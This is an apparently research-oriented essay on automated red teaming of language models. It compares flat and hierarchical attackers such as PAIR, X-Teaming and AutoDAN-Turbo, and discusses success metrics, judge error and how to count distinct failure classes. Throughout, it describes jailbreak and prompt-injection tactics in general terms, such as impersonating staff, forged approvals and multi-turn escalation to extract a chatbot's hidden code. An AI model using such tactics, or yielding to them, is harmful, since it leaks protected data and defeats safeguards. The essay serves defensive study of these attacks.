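# Hierarchical automated adversaries: does splitting strategy from execution find new kinds of AI failure?

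## How flat and hierarchical attackers work

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to learn how it fails before someone else does. A tester picks something the system should never do, such as explaining how to commit a crime or leaking a customer's details, and looks for an input that makes the system do it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model past its safety training. People used to write such inputs by hand, and many still do. Automated red teaming uses a program, usually another language model, to search for them. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard way to find jailbreaks at scale.

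Some of these programs are flat, meaning that a single process picks each message directly. Others are hierarchical. In these, a planner chooses a strategy, which is an approach that could be worded in many ways, and an executor writes the messages. People who build hierarchical attackers usually report that these succeed more often than flat ones. It is still unclear whether the split uncovers kinds of failure that a flat attacker would miss, or only finds the same kinds more often or with fewer resources.

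### The loop

A test needs a goal (the forbidden behavior), an attacker that writes the messages, a target that answers them, and a judge. The judge is a model or a simple rule that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Feedback is whatever the attacker then receives before its next try. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses such a loop. GPT-Red sends a prompt to one of OpenAI's models, reads the response, adjusts its attack and tries again, dropping attacks that fail and pursuing further those that work.

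Cost is the usual reason for automating red teaming. Manual red teaming is expensive and cannot keep pace with release schedules, according to *AutoRISE* (2026). Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta designed the program in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024) to stress-test known risks in bulk, so that human testers could explore new ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had a more ambitious goal in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024). They wanted their program to find rare failures and produce attacks that differ from one another.

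Most researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR). The name is misleading because ASR is the share of goals the attacker met, not the share of attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A goal met on the fiftieth try counts as much as one met on the first, so retries raise the ASR even if the attacker gets no better. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works one time in a hundred will therefore work at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 0.98.

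The effect is large in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 requests, using no jailbreak and a high randomness setting, and got a success rate of 0.83. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about as many tries, and the best scored 0.88 under a similar but not identical judge.

ASR@n means success within n attempts, but researchers define an attempt differently. Pavlova and colleagues' ASR@10 allows ten separate conversations of up to five turns each, whereas *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) counts the turns of one conversation.

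Judges also make mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the balance between missed failures and wrong flags differs between the targets, so the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

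### One goal, two attackers

One example of a harmless goal for an attacker is to get an online shop's chat assistant to reveal a staff discount code. The assistant's instructions contain the code, but it must not reveal it. The judge scores each answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (the code itself).

A flat attacker starts by asking for the code. The assistant declines, and the judge returns a 1. Given its own message, the refusal and the score, the attacker writes another message, this time posing as a cashier who has misplaced the code. That fails too, so it poses as a manager in a hurry, then as an auditor. No part of the program records whether the auditor is a new approach or a variation on the cashier.

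The standard example of this design is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. One language model writes a candidate prompt, the target responds, and a judge marks the attempt as a success or failure. After a failure, the prompt, response and mark go back to the attacker. The attacker receives the full record of its attempts and adds an assessment of how each new prompt improves on the earlier ones, while the target receives only the current prompt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such streams in parallel for up to three rounds each, or at most 90 queries per goal. Against models of that period, PAIR achieved 88 of 100 goals on Vicuna-13B, 48 on GPT-4 and none on Claude 2.

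Newer work has improved this kind of search without adding a level above the prompt writer. Hu and colleagues keep training the attacker while it attacks each goal. With 120 samples per goal, their average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a method that only draws repeated samples.

In a hierarchical attacker, the planner receives the goal and writes a plan before any message is sent. The plan describes the customer, the situation, and the order in which topics come up. Suppose the customer believes the shop has overcharged her. The plan might have four steps: complain, ask how discounts work, ask the shop to recheck the total, and request a corrected receipt that shows the code. The executor receives the plan, the current step, the conversation so far and the judge's latest score, and uses them to write one message.

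If the score holds or rises, the executor moves to the next step. If the score drops, the attacker rewords the message and retries the same step without consulting the planner. The planner runs again only if the executor has used all four steps and still has no code. It then receives the transcript and scores and adds more steps, keeping the same customer and grievance. The attacker leaves plans with other customers for later. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that follows this schedule, built from a planner, a prompt writer, a judge and a component that repairs weak prompts.

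In a hierarchical attacker, the strategy level sends a plan to the execution level and receives a scored transcript back. The execution level can change the wording many times while keeping the same approach, which a flat attacker cannot guarantee.

### Three ways to divide the work

In X-Teaming, both levels are language models working from written instructions. Li, He and colleagues (2026) use the same division in Mastermind, the attacker they present in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. They add a controller that monitors the conversation and can change tactics midway while keeping the overall aim. They also object that X-Teaming stays within human habits such as role-play. This objection matters because an executor can only carry out strategies that the level above it supplies.

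A different design replaces the planner with a stored set of strategies. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as text that raises the judge's score when added to a prompt. The program starts with no strategies and logs many attempts. It then draws two attempts from the log, and if one scored higher, a summarizing model compares their prompts and records what changed, with a name, a definition and an example. The program files that entry under the target's response to the lower-scoring prompt, converted into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar responses lie close together.

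When the shop assistant refuses, the program retrieves strategies by looking for similar stored refusals. It ranks the matching strategies by how much they raised the score before and gives the best few to the prompt writer. If the library holds only weak strategies for the case, the program instructs the prompt writer to avoid them and invent something else.

A strategy is added to the library only if it raises the score, so the library favours whatever has already worked. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a later variant with separate libraries for effective, promising and ineffective strategies, so that it also keeps a usable record of failed approaches.

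The remaining design trains both levels by reinforcement learning. At each step, a program chooses an action based on the current state and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over possible actions, and training adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For an attacker, the policy is usually a language model, the state includes the goal and any conversation so far, the action is a message, and the reward comes from the judge.

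*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The attacker writes a group of attempts at one goal, and each attempt gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in four draws out the discount code and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed attempt about −0.58. Training then shifts the policy towards the successful attempt. In this basic form, the calculation does not favor variety, and repeating the same successful trick earns the reward again.

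A two-level attacker uses two trained policies, one to choose the approach and one to write the text. In Belaire and colleagues' attacker, the upper policy issues a short guide at every turn, and the lower one writes the message one word fragment at a time. *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a mixed design that trains the prompt writer by reinforcement learning but generates its strategies by other means.

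These designs differ in how often the upper level acts. X-Teaming's planner acts again only when a plan runs out, AutoDAN-Turbo looks up strategies again between attempts, and the upper policy in Belaire and colleagues' design acts before every message. A strategy that changes with every message is hard to distinguish from a note the attacker writes to itself, so designs called "hierarchical" can involve very different amounts of planning.

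Beutel and colleagues also split their attacker in two, but their method varies the attacker's goals, while a planner varies the ways of reaching a goal. One step generates a varied list of goals, each with its own test of success, and the other trains a model to reach them. In the shop, the attacker would try to get supplier prices and customer addresses as well as the discount code.

### Levels are not turns

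Whether an attacker has a planner is separate from whether its attacks are single-turn or multi-turn. A single-turn attack consists of one message, while a multi-turn attack builds over several messages in the same conversation. Attackers with or without a planner can produce either kind. Many hierarchical attackers also hold long conversations, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one feature for those of the other.

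| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | PAIR, by Chao and colleagues | SEMA, by Feng and colleagues |
| **Hierarchical** | AutoDAN-Turbo, by Liu and colleagues | X-Teaming, by Rahman and colleagues |

PAIR counts as single-turn despite its many rounds because the target answers each prompt with no memory of the others. SEMA is the least familiar combination. One trained model writes the entire sequence of messages in advance, without preset strategies or replies from the target. Rahman and colleagues compare X-Teaming with PAIR, which is in the opposite corner of the table. The two differ in both the number of levels and the number of turns, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the gap in success.

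Crescendo, the attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), is hard to classify as flat or hierarchical. It starts with innocent questions and escalates in small steps, and the automated version writes each prompt based on the target's last reply, but the overall strategy is always the same. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which breaks such attacks into modules, lists Crescendo's strategy as fixed and X-Teaming's as dynamic. If a hierarchical attacker has to choose its strategy, Crescendo is flat, because its designers made the choice before the attack began. PAIR also has some strategy built in. Its attacker works from three instruction templates, built around logical appeal, endorsement by an authority and role-play, but nothing in the loop chooses among them based on the target's behavior.

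GOAT, the program of Pavlova and colleagues, is another borderline case. At each turn, a single model writes an observation about the conversation, a thought about progress, a strategy drawn from seven techniques, and then the message itself, all in one output. The model chooses its strategy explicitly, but the same process also carries it out, so GOAT is flat by the definition used here. If the advantage of a hierarchy comes only from naming an approach before writing, GOAT should have that advantage too, and a separate planner would be unnecessary.

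### One weakness or ten

Suppose the shop's assistant guards 100 secrets and an attacker extracts 80 of them. If all 80 leaked because the assistant believes anyone who claims to be staff, one repair would stop every leak. If the assistant instead has ten unrelated faults, each responsible for eight secrets, the same repair would leave 72 exposed. The success rate is 80% in both cases, so a tester who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart, and might fix one fault and release the system with the other nine.

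There is good reason to worry that attackers will search narrowly. Beutel and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning drives attackers to repeat nearly identical successful attacks. Liu and colleagues, who designed STAR, use the term "strategy collapse" for the drift towards a few approaches that already work, such as role-play. They say it affects both PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, although AutoDAN-Turbo has a strategy library. STAR is a rival to both systems, so this claim needs independent evidence. If it holds, adding a strategy level is not enough to make an attacker search widely, even though a planner can put an approach aside and order a different one.

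## What would count as a new kind of failure

Whether a hierarchical attacker finds new kinds of failure depends on what counts as new. Researchers call a failure new if it involves a new wording, a new strategy, a new cause in the target or a new consequence. Suppose a tester has already got the discount code out of the shop's assistant by posing as a cashier who has misplaced it. Four later finds could each be new in a different one of these ways.

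| What is new | The later find | What differs from the cashier's message |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A longer, politer message from the same cashier | The text |
| Strategy | A forged order note that records a manager's approval | The approach, though the assistant again believes an unchecked claim |
| Cause | A request for a corrected receipt, onto which the assistant copies its hidden instructions | The fault in the assistant |
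| Consequence | The cashier's message, now asking for a customer's address | The harm |

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classify prompt injections (texts that override the instructions an AI system is supposed to follow) only by how they are built. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, leaves out the attacker's goal and the channel that carries the text, because an attacker can change either and reuse the same construction.

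A failure should count as a new kind only if it has a new cause. Developers attack their own systems to repair them, and a failure that an existing repair already covers gives them nothing new to fix. A new consequence can make a repair more urgent, since a leaked address is worse than a leaked discount code, but it doesn't require a different repair. A new strategy that works where older ones fail may have exposed a different fault, but someone has to check.

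### The repair test

Two failures belong to the same class if one repair removes both. A developer can test this by repairing the target against one failure and then trying the other again. Suppose the shop makes the assistant accept staff authority only from a login. That stops the original message, the politer version, the forged approval and the request for an address, but the receipt attack still works. The five attacks therefore fall into two classes.

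Whether failures count as one class or several depends on how broad the repair is. A filter for the word "cashier" stops the original message but not the same message from a "till worker", so these would count as two classes. Switching the assistant off stops everything, so all failures would count as one class. A fair test needs a repair that stops rewordings the developer had not seen but still lets the assistant serve customers.

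*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports results for three defenses against an automated attacker called ASPIRE. The defense that lowered the attacker's success rate the most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities that ASPIRE had found, while one of the others removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

A harder problem is that developers rarely know the cause of a failure. The missing login is visible in the shop's design, but a language model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers. The usual repair is more training on successful attacks, and nobody can tell in advance which other attacks that training will stop. Many attacks also combine techniques. The median injection template that Damianakis and Psounis labeled for PIAtlas used three. If an attack can work through either of two weaknesses, it still works after one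 is repaired, and the test wrongly places it outside the class for that weakness.

PIAtlas includes a version of the repair test in its rules. It adds a class only if the class works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, does not fit as a technique within one, recurs in at least three independent sources, and calls for a different kind of defense. For example, a developer can defend against forged system messages by marking off trusted text structurally, but appeals to emotion or authority call for a model that resists persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis derived PIAtlas's mechanisms by reasoning about how a model handles instructions, and they call the current number of classes, six, a heuristic. They did not repair a model class by class and count the attacks that still worked.

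In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring repair. They ran two flat attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against AI agents, models that use tools such as email. Reinforcement learning trains both attackers to write injections, which are instructions in outside content that hijack an agent when it reads them. They then trained copies of the agent to resist each attacker's successful injections, and attacked the copies with three methods not represented in either attacker's set.

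An attacker that succeeds more often may not have covered more weaknesses. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%, but training on PISmith's injections produced the weaker agent. After reinforcement learning, the strongest of the three unseen attacks succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's injections, and on 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection gave the weaker agent in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

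The test set had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Two of the four gaps are one task each and a third is two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the Qwen3-4B result. That result is enough to show that an attacker with twice the success rate can supply worse material for repair, but it doesn't show how many causes either attacker had reached.

Some of these repairs also damaged the agent. When He and colleagues trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate correct actions in the presence of RL-Hammer's injections, its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40.21% to 15.46%. An agent that completes few tasks will also complete few of an attacker's, so a lower attack success rate does not always mean a weakness is gone.

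### Measuring variety instead

Repair experiments take a lot of work, so most researchers measure the variety of the attacks instead. But varied attacks can all exploit the same weakness. For example, an attacker might send the shop's assistant a short request posing as a cashier, a formal letter in French posing as an auditor, a bug report posing as a programmer and a rhyme posing as the company's founder. All four would work because the assistant believes what people say about themselves, and the login would stop them all.

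Conversely, almost identical messages can expose different failures. One customer asks for a corrected receipt, and another asks for one as a spreadsheet. The receipt leaks the code because the assistant copies its instructions into the notes field, but the spreadsheet leaks it because the export program includes hidden columns, so the shop needs two repairs.

Mean pairwise embedding distance is one common measure of variety. A program converts each attack into an embedding and averages the distance over all pairs. For n attacks with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the usual formula is

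D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

where the sum runs over every pair and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used this distance to track an attacker through training. Tava summed D over the goals and divided by the same sum for the untrained attacker. After 24 updates the ratio was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, so the attacks had lost more than a third of their spread. Over the same period, the success rate on the first attempt rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. The ratio measures only the spread of the attacks' text, so it doesn't show whether the attacker stopped reaching some class of failure.

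General-purpose embeddings reflect topic and wording more than technique. Damianakis and Psounis grouped 4,663 attack templates by embedding and compared the groups with their PIAtlas labels. Agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.51 when they instructed the embedding model to represent how each text works rather than what it requests. Even then, only 0.3% of pairs that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks landed in the same group, compared with 15% of random pairs. An attacker can exploit this weakness. As He and colleagues note, RL-Hammer earned its reward for diversity by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text while reusing the same strategy.

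Nearest-neighbor distance is the distance from an attack to the one most like it, or to its k-th closest. It shows clumps that an average over all pairs can hide. Suppose ten attacks form two clumps of five near-copies, with a distance of 1 between the clumps. Of the 45 pairs, 25 cross between clumps, so the mean pairwise distance is about 0.56, even though each attack's nearest-neighbor distance is almost 0.

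Nearest-neighbor entropy builds on the same idea. *RedRFT* (2025) describes a version that estimates the density around each prompt from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, then averages the negative logarithm of those densities. The result is highest when the prompts are spread evenly. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) applies distance and entropy to strategies rather than single prompts, but evenly spaced strategies can still exploit the same fault.

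PIPETTE includes a more direct measure of strategy. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and a program condenses the descriptions into a small dictionary of recurring strategies. Another model scores, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explains attacks from other sources. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's dictionary leveled off near 0.20, even though the attacker kept adding successful attacks to its collection. This measure is less affected by filler text than a distance between prompts is, but it relies on a language model to identify strategies correctly, and it doesn't identify the causes of the failures.

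Other researchers count categories. In AutoPI, technique coverage is the share of PIAtlas techniques with at least one successful injection. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) maps failures by risk category, such as cybercrime or misinformation. Risk categories are consequences, so a developer can use the map to see where harm gets through, but not how many faults are responsible.

A plain count also treats a technique that worked once the same as one that worked 500 times. Entropy over the categories accounts for frequency: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of successes in category i. Tava uses seven strategy labels plus "other" and divides H by ln 8, so a score of 1 means successes are spread evenly across all eight. Any such score depends on who drew up the list, and a longer list gives finer distinctions even when the target stays the same.

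*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts each combination of consequence, injection method and environment (such as a mailbox or a calendar) as a separate vulnerability, so it can count one weakness many times. If an agent obeys any instruction phrased as a to-do item, an attacker that uses this method to cause five harmful consequences in each of four environments finds 20 "vulnerabilities" that a single fix might remove.

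For agents, researchers can also count the distinct sequences of tool calls in successful attacks. *T-MAP* (2026) uses this count to check category grids, since an attacker could fill most of a grid by applying different styles to one sequence of actions. A sequence is harder to fake than a change of tone because it records what the agent did, but it doesn't show why the agent did it. The same fault might lead an agent to read a file and email it in one attack, and to look up a contact between those two steps in another.

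Low variety on any of these measures is a good reason to suspect that an attacker is repeating itself, but high variety is much weaker evidence that the failures have several causes, because none of the measures involves repairing the target.

### Three attackers, five classes

Suppose, unrealistically, that a tester knows the cause of every failure. Three attackers each try the same 100 goals with the same budget. For each goal an attacker achieves, the tester records the class of failure that made it possible.

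| Attacker | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Goals broken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| C | 15 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 45 |

B has the highest success rate, 20 percentage points above A's. But if A is the existing tool, only C has found a new kind of failure. Once the developer repairs classes 1 to 3, every attack that A and B found stops working, while 12 of C's still succeed. B is still useful for checking how thorough a repair is, because it reaches more goals within the classes it covers.

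This kind of reversal happens in practice, at least for techniques. In the AutoPI tests, the attacker that covered the most techniques broke about half as many scenarios as the attacker with the highest success rate.

The zeros for B in the table mean that it recorded no success in classes 4 and 5, but they don't show that it could not succeed there. If attackers stop at their first success on each goal, B might also have broken some of its 80 goals through class 4 had it continued.

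### Why a miss is weak evidence

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. If 300 attempts all fail, the chance of success could still be 1% per attempt, and an assistant that faced a million such attempts might fail 10,000 times.

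The bound is looser for any one class. An attacker that divides 300 attempts equally among six classes makes only 50 in each, and 50 failures don't rule out a success chance as high as about 6%. The bound also assumes that attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker's are not, because each message builds on the last. It also applies only to the kind of attempt the attacker makes, so 300 failed versions of the cashier's story provide almost no evidence about the receipt.

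Qiao and colleagues report a 0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of their six risk categories. They attribute it to robust safeguards, but add that their search failed "within budget" and that longer runs or different starting strategies might change the result. Their settings allowed 225 trial conversations per category (five generations of 15 candidate strategies, with three trials each). Even if all 225 had been independent and every attack had failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 1.3%.

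One attacker sometimes succeeds where another has missed. Damianakis and Psounis found that three techniques, including emotional appeals, never worked for AutoPI's broadest search but did work for a rival attacker on the same benchmark and target. They also cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but had not exhausted it. It is therefore fair to say of most misses that the attacker did not find the failure within its budget. Claiming that it cannot find the failure requires an argument about how the attacker works, such as proof that it never produces a certain kind of message.

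### Five tests for a claim of novelty

A study that credits a hierarchical attacker with a new failure class should pass five tests.

1. The attackers have equal budgets, including retries and training. Equal numbers of attempts may not be enough. In the AutoPI tests, an attempt by one rival used more than 20 times as much computing as an attempt by AutoPI.

2. The attackers have equal information. If the planner receives a list of known techniques and the flat attacker does not, the list may explain the difference. So may earlier contact with the target. One of AutoPI's rivals had built its strategy library on the same benchmark and model that the test used.

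3. The same judge scores every attacker, and someone has checked its errors for each attack method separately. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that attacks containing strings of nonsense may provoke confused answers that judges mistake for successes.

4. The researchers compare failures class by class, by repair where possible and by technique otherwise. They should compare equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to fill a category.

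5. A flat attacker cannot reach the class. The researchers should run one on the goals in question with a larger budget, and again with the winning strategy written into its instructions. If it succeeds with three times the budget, the split made the class cheaper to find. If it succeeds once it has the strategy, the idea made the difference, and the flat attacker did not need a separate planner to carry it out. If it still fails, the 3/n bound applies to that failure too, so the researchers should report how many attempts it made.

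## What theory says a split can add and what it can lose

A hierarchical attacker can find a failure that a flat attacker cannot only if it can send something the flat attacker never would. Under fairly mild conditions, everything it can send is something the flat attacker might also send. But a planner changes how often the attacker tries each approach, which can make one failure thousands of times easier to find and prevent the attacker from finding another.

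### The reachability argument

The shop's assistant receives only a customer's messages, not the plan behind them. Every hierarchical attack therefore reaches its target as a sequence of messages, or of actions if the attacker uses tools. The assistant responds to that sequence in the same way whether one process or two produced it.

The next premise is that a flat attacker can send the same sequence. This requires the same possible outputs and the same observations, including the target's replies, the judge's scores and any stored record that the planner uses. A language model that samples its words can in principle write any text up to its length limit, although some common settings discard unlikely words and so exclude some texts.

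The flat attacker also usually needs a memory to match a two-level one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, showed that any two-level policy is equivalent to a flat policy over basic actions, but the flat policy's choices usually depend on earlier steps as well as the current state. For example, picking up an object and putting it down can call for different movements from the same position, so the position alone doesn't determine the next movement.

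The last premise is unlimited search. If every independent try has the same chance of producing the sequence, enough retries make success almost certain, however small that chance is. Strategy collapse can break this premise, because the attacker's chance of trying a different strategy may shrink towards zero.

If all three premises hold, the split adds no failures. Sutton and colleagues write that "one can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions" as with options, their name for extended courses of action. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, make the same point about Markovian settings, where the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. A conversation with a chat assistant is Markovian if the state is the full transcript, as it is in Belaire and colleagues' two-level attacker.

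A flat attacker with enough memory can imitate any planner and executor, but a planner limited to a short list of strategies may be unable to imitate a flat attacker.

It also leaves open which failures an attacker is likely to find within a finite budget. Suppose a flat attacker produces a certain attack once in a million tries and a hierarchical one produces it once in a hundred. Both can find it, but after 300 tries the flat attacker has a 0.03% chance of having done so and the hierarchical attacker has a 95% chance. But the probabilities of all possible attacks add up to 1, so a planner that makes some attacks more likely makes others less likely.

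### Eight framings and five turns

Suppose the shop's assistant reveals the code only to someone who poses as an overcharged customer for five messages in a row. The attacker can choose from eight framings, each an account of who the customer is and why she is asking. If it picks a framing at random for each message, the chance of picking the right one all five times is (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768. If it picks one at random and uses it for all five messages, the chance is 1 in 8.

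After 20 tries, the attacker that chooses independently has about a 0.06% chance of success, compared with 93% for the one that commits. The attacker that chooses independently would need about 87,500 tries to reach 93%.

Now suppose the assistant gives in only if the customer complains for three messages and then poses as an accountant for two. An attacker that chooses each message's framing independently still has a 1 in 32,768 chance per try, because each message still needs one particular framing. A planner that commits to one framing for the whole conversation never succeeds. If it can choose again before the fourth message, its chance rises to 1 in 64 per try, but its chance on the original attack falls to 1 in 64 as well.

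A flat language model, however, receives its own earlier messages, so its choices aren't independent. A model that has just written as an angry customer will probably continue as one. If it opens with a random framing, keeps the previous one with probability 0.9 at each later turn, and otherwise switches to one of the other seven at random, most of the planner's advantage disappears.

| How the attacker chooses | Chance after 20 tries: same framing throughout | Chance after 20 tries: switch after the third message |
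|---|---:|---:|
| Independently for each message | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Once for the whole conversation | 93% | 0% |
| Once at the start and again before the fourth message | 27% | 27% |
| Flat model that usually keeps its last framing | 82% | 2.6% |

A flat attacker can also choose a framing at the start and stick to it, and sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy gives the same commitment without a planner. So commitment within a conversation is a weak reason to add a planning level.

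Variety between conversations is a better reason to split. The table assumes that the flat attacker is equally likely to open with any of the eight framings. If it opens with the right one only once in a thousand conversations, it has at most a 2% chance of success in 20 conversations, however consistent it is afterwards. A planner that lists all eight framings and crosses each off after use will try the right one within eight conversations. A flat attacker could do the same, but someone would have to give it the list and tell it not to repeat any.

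Training may not supply that variety. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that a language model in reinforcement learning explores only by varying its output one token, or word fragment, at a time. It reports that reinforcing controllers inside the model, instead of its choice of tokens, let the model learn from rare rewards where standard fine-tuning failed. An upper level may therefore help even inside a single network, so the result doesn't show that a separate planner is needed.

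### Options and when to abandon them

Sutton and colleagues' options are a precise version of the commitment in this example. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, which contains the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy π, which chooses actions while the option lasts;
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

One of their examples is opening a door. The agent may start when a door is present, the policy is to reach for the handle and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. For an attacker on the shop, an option could be to pose as an overcharged customer until the assistant issues a receipt or refuses twice. The planner would choose among options, and each option's policy would write the messages.

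Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of four connected rooms. Their planning method estimates how good each position is and updates those estimates in rounds, starting from the goal. When the agent planned with single-cell moves, accurate estimates spread by one cell per round. When it planned with options such as "walk to this doorway", every position had an accurate estimate after two rounds.

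In that test, the goal was a doorway. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never fully solve the task, because each one ended at a doorway, so the hierarchy had ruled out the best solution. Giving the agent its single-cell moves back removed the problem, and the doorway options still sped up planning. The corresponding repair for an attacker is to let the planner choose individual messages as well as whole strategies. But adding choices can also slow planning down, as it did in work they cite.

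An agent can also abandon an option before it ends. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that switches whenever choosing again is worth more than continuing never does worse on average than one that finishes every option. It does better if there is some chance that it will switch early. In their navigation example, an agent that walked all the way to each landmark took 600 steps to reach its goal. Switching early cut this to 474, and the best possible route with basic movements took 425.

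The proof assumes that the agent knows these values, but an attacker has to estimate them from the judge's scores. In the attack that needs a switch after the third message, the scores might stay at 1 until the code appears. The planner would then have no sign that it should switch, and being allowed to interrupt a strategy would help little until the attacker had succeeded at least once by other means.

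### When each step is best and the whole is not

Even when a hierarchy permits the best solution, the lower level may be trained to avoid it. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, separates two standards that a hierarchical policy can meet. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more reward overall. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Writing V for the expected total reward,

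V(recursively optimal) ≤ V(hierarchically optimal) ≤ V(optimal).

Dietterich gives the example of a robot that has to get from one room to a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. The hierarchy has one subtask for leaving the first room and another for reaching the goal, and the first subtask treats both doors as equally good. If the robot starts 3 moves from the upper door and 1 from the lower, the best policy for the first subtask is to take the lower door. The whole trip then takes 7 moves, but it would take 5 through the upper door.

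An executor rewarded for each step separately can make the same mistake. Suppose its current step is to find out how discounts work. A blunt question gets a detailed answer and a high score, but makes the assistant more likely to refuse later requests. If the executor asks casually, the answer is vaguer, but the assistant will still issue the corrected receipt two messages later. Rewarding only the current step trains the executor to ask the blunt question, and the planner may then treat the receipt strategy as one that doesn't work.

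A simple fix for the maze is to give the robot a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower, but the designer has to know those numbers in advance. Dietterich describes a method that starts with estimates and revises them, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. He accepts recursive optimality because it allows each subtask to be solved independently of where it will be used, so the solution can be reused elsewhere. A library of attack strategies can be reused in the same way, with the same risk that the best solution to each subtask may not be best for the whole task.

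### Where the benefit came from in robot tasks

Hierarchical agents often beat flat ones in practice despite these theoretical drawbacks. Nachum and colleagues investigated why, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. In the hierarchical agents, an upper policy gave a lower one a new instruction every ten steps, usually a place to go. These agents performed well, while standard flat agents made almost no progress in ten million training steps.

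The researchers separated four explanations that people often treat as one. Two concern how easily an agent learns from its experience, and two concern what experience it collects.

| Claimed benefit | Reason it might help | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer periods | Rewards reach earlier decisions sooner | It helps, but flat agents can get the same benefit |
| Training on meaningful actions | A destination is easier to evaluate than a force on a joint | Negligible |
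| Exploring over longer periods | Sustained movement covers more ground than jitter | Important, for flat agents too |
| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random destinations teach more than random forces | Important, for flat agents too |

To test the training explanations, they trained a flat "shadow" agent that took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and learned from rewards summed over several steps. It performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the simplest maze. Summed rewards alone did not fix an ordinary flat agent's poor performance, so the hierarchical agent's experience was essential.

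Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents two better ways to explore. In the first, Explore & Exploit, one policy learned the task while another learned to reach randomly chosen places. The program switched between them at random, keeping each choice for several steps. In the second, Switching Ensemble, five policies learned the task and took turns in the same way. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the maze with a block, and Switching Ensemble fell short on the task where the robot had to push an obstacle aside.

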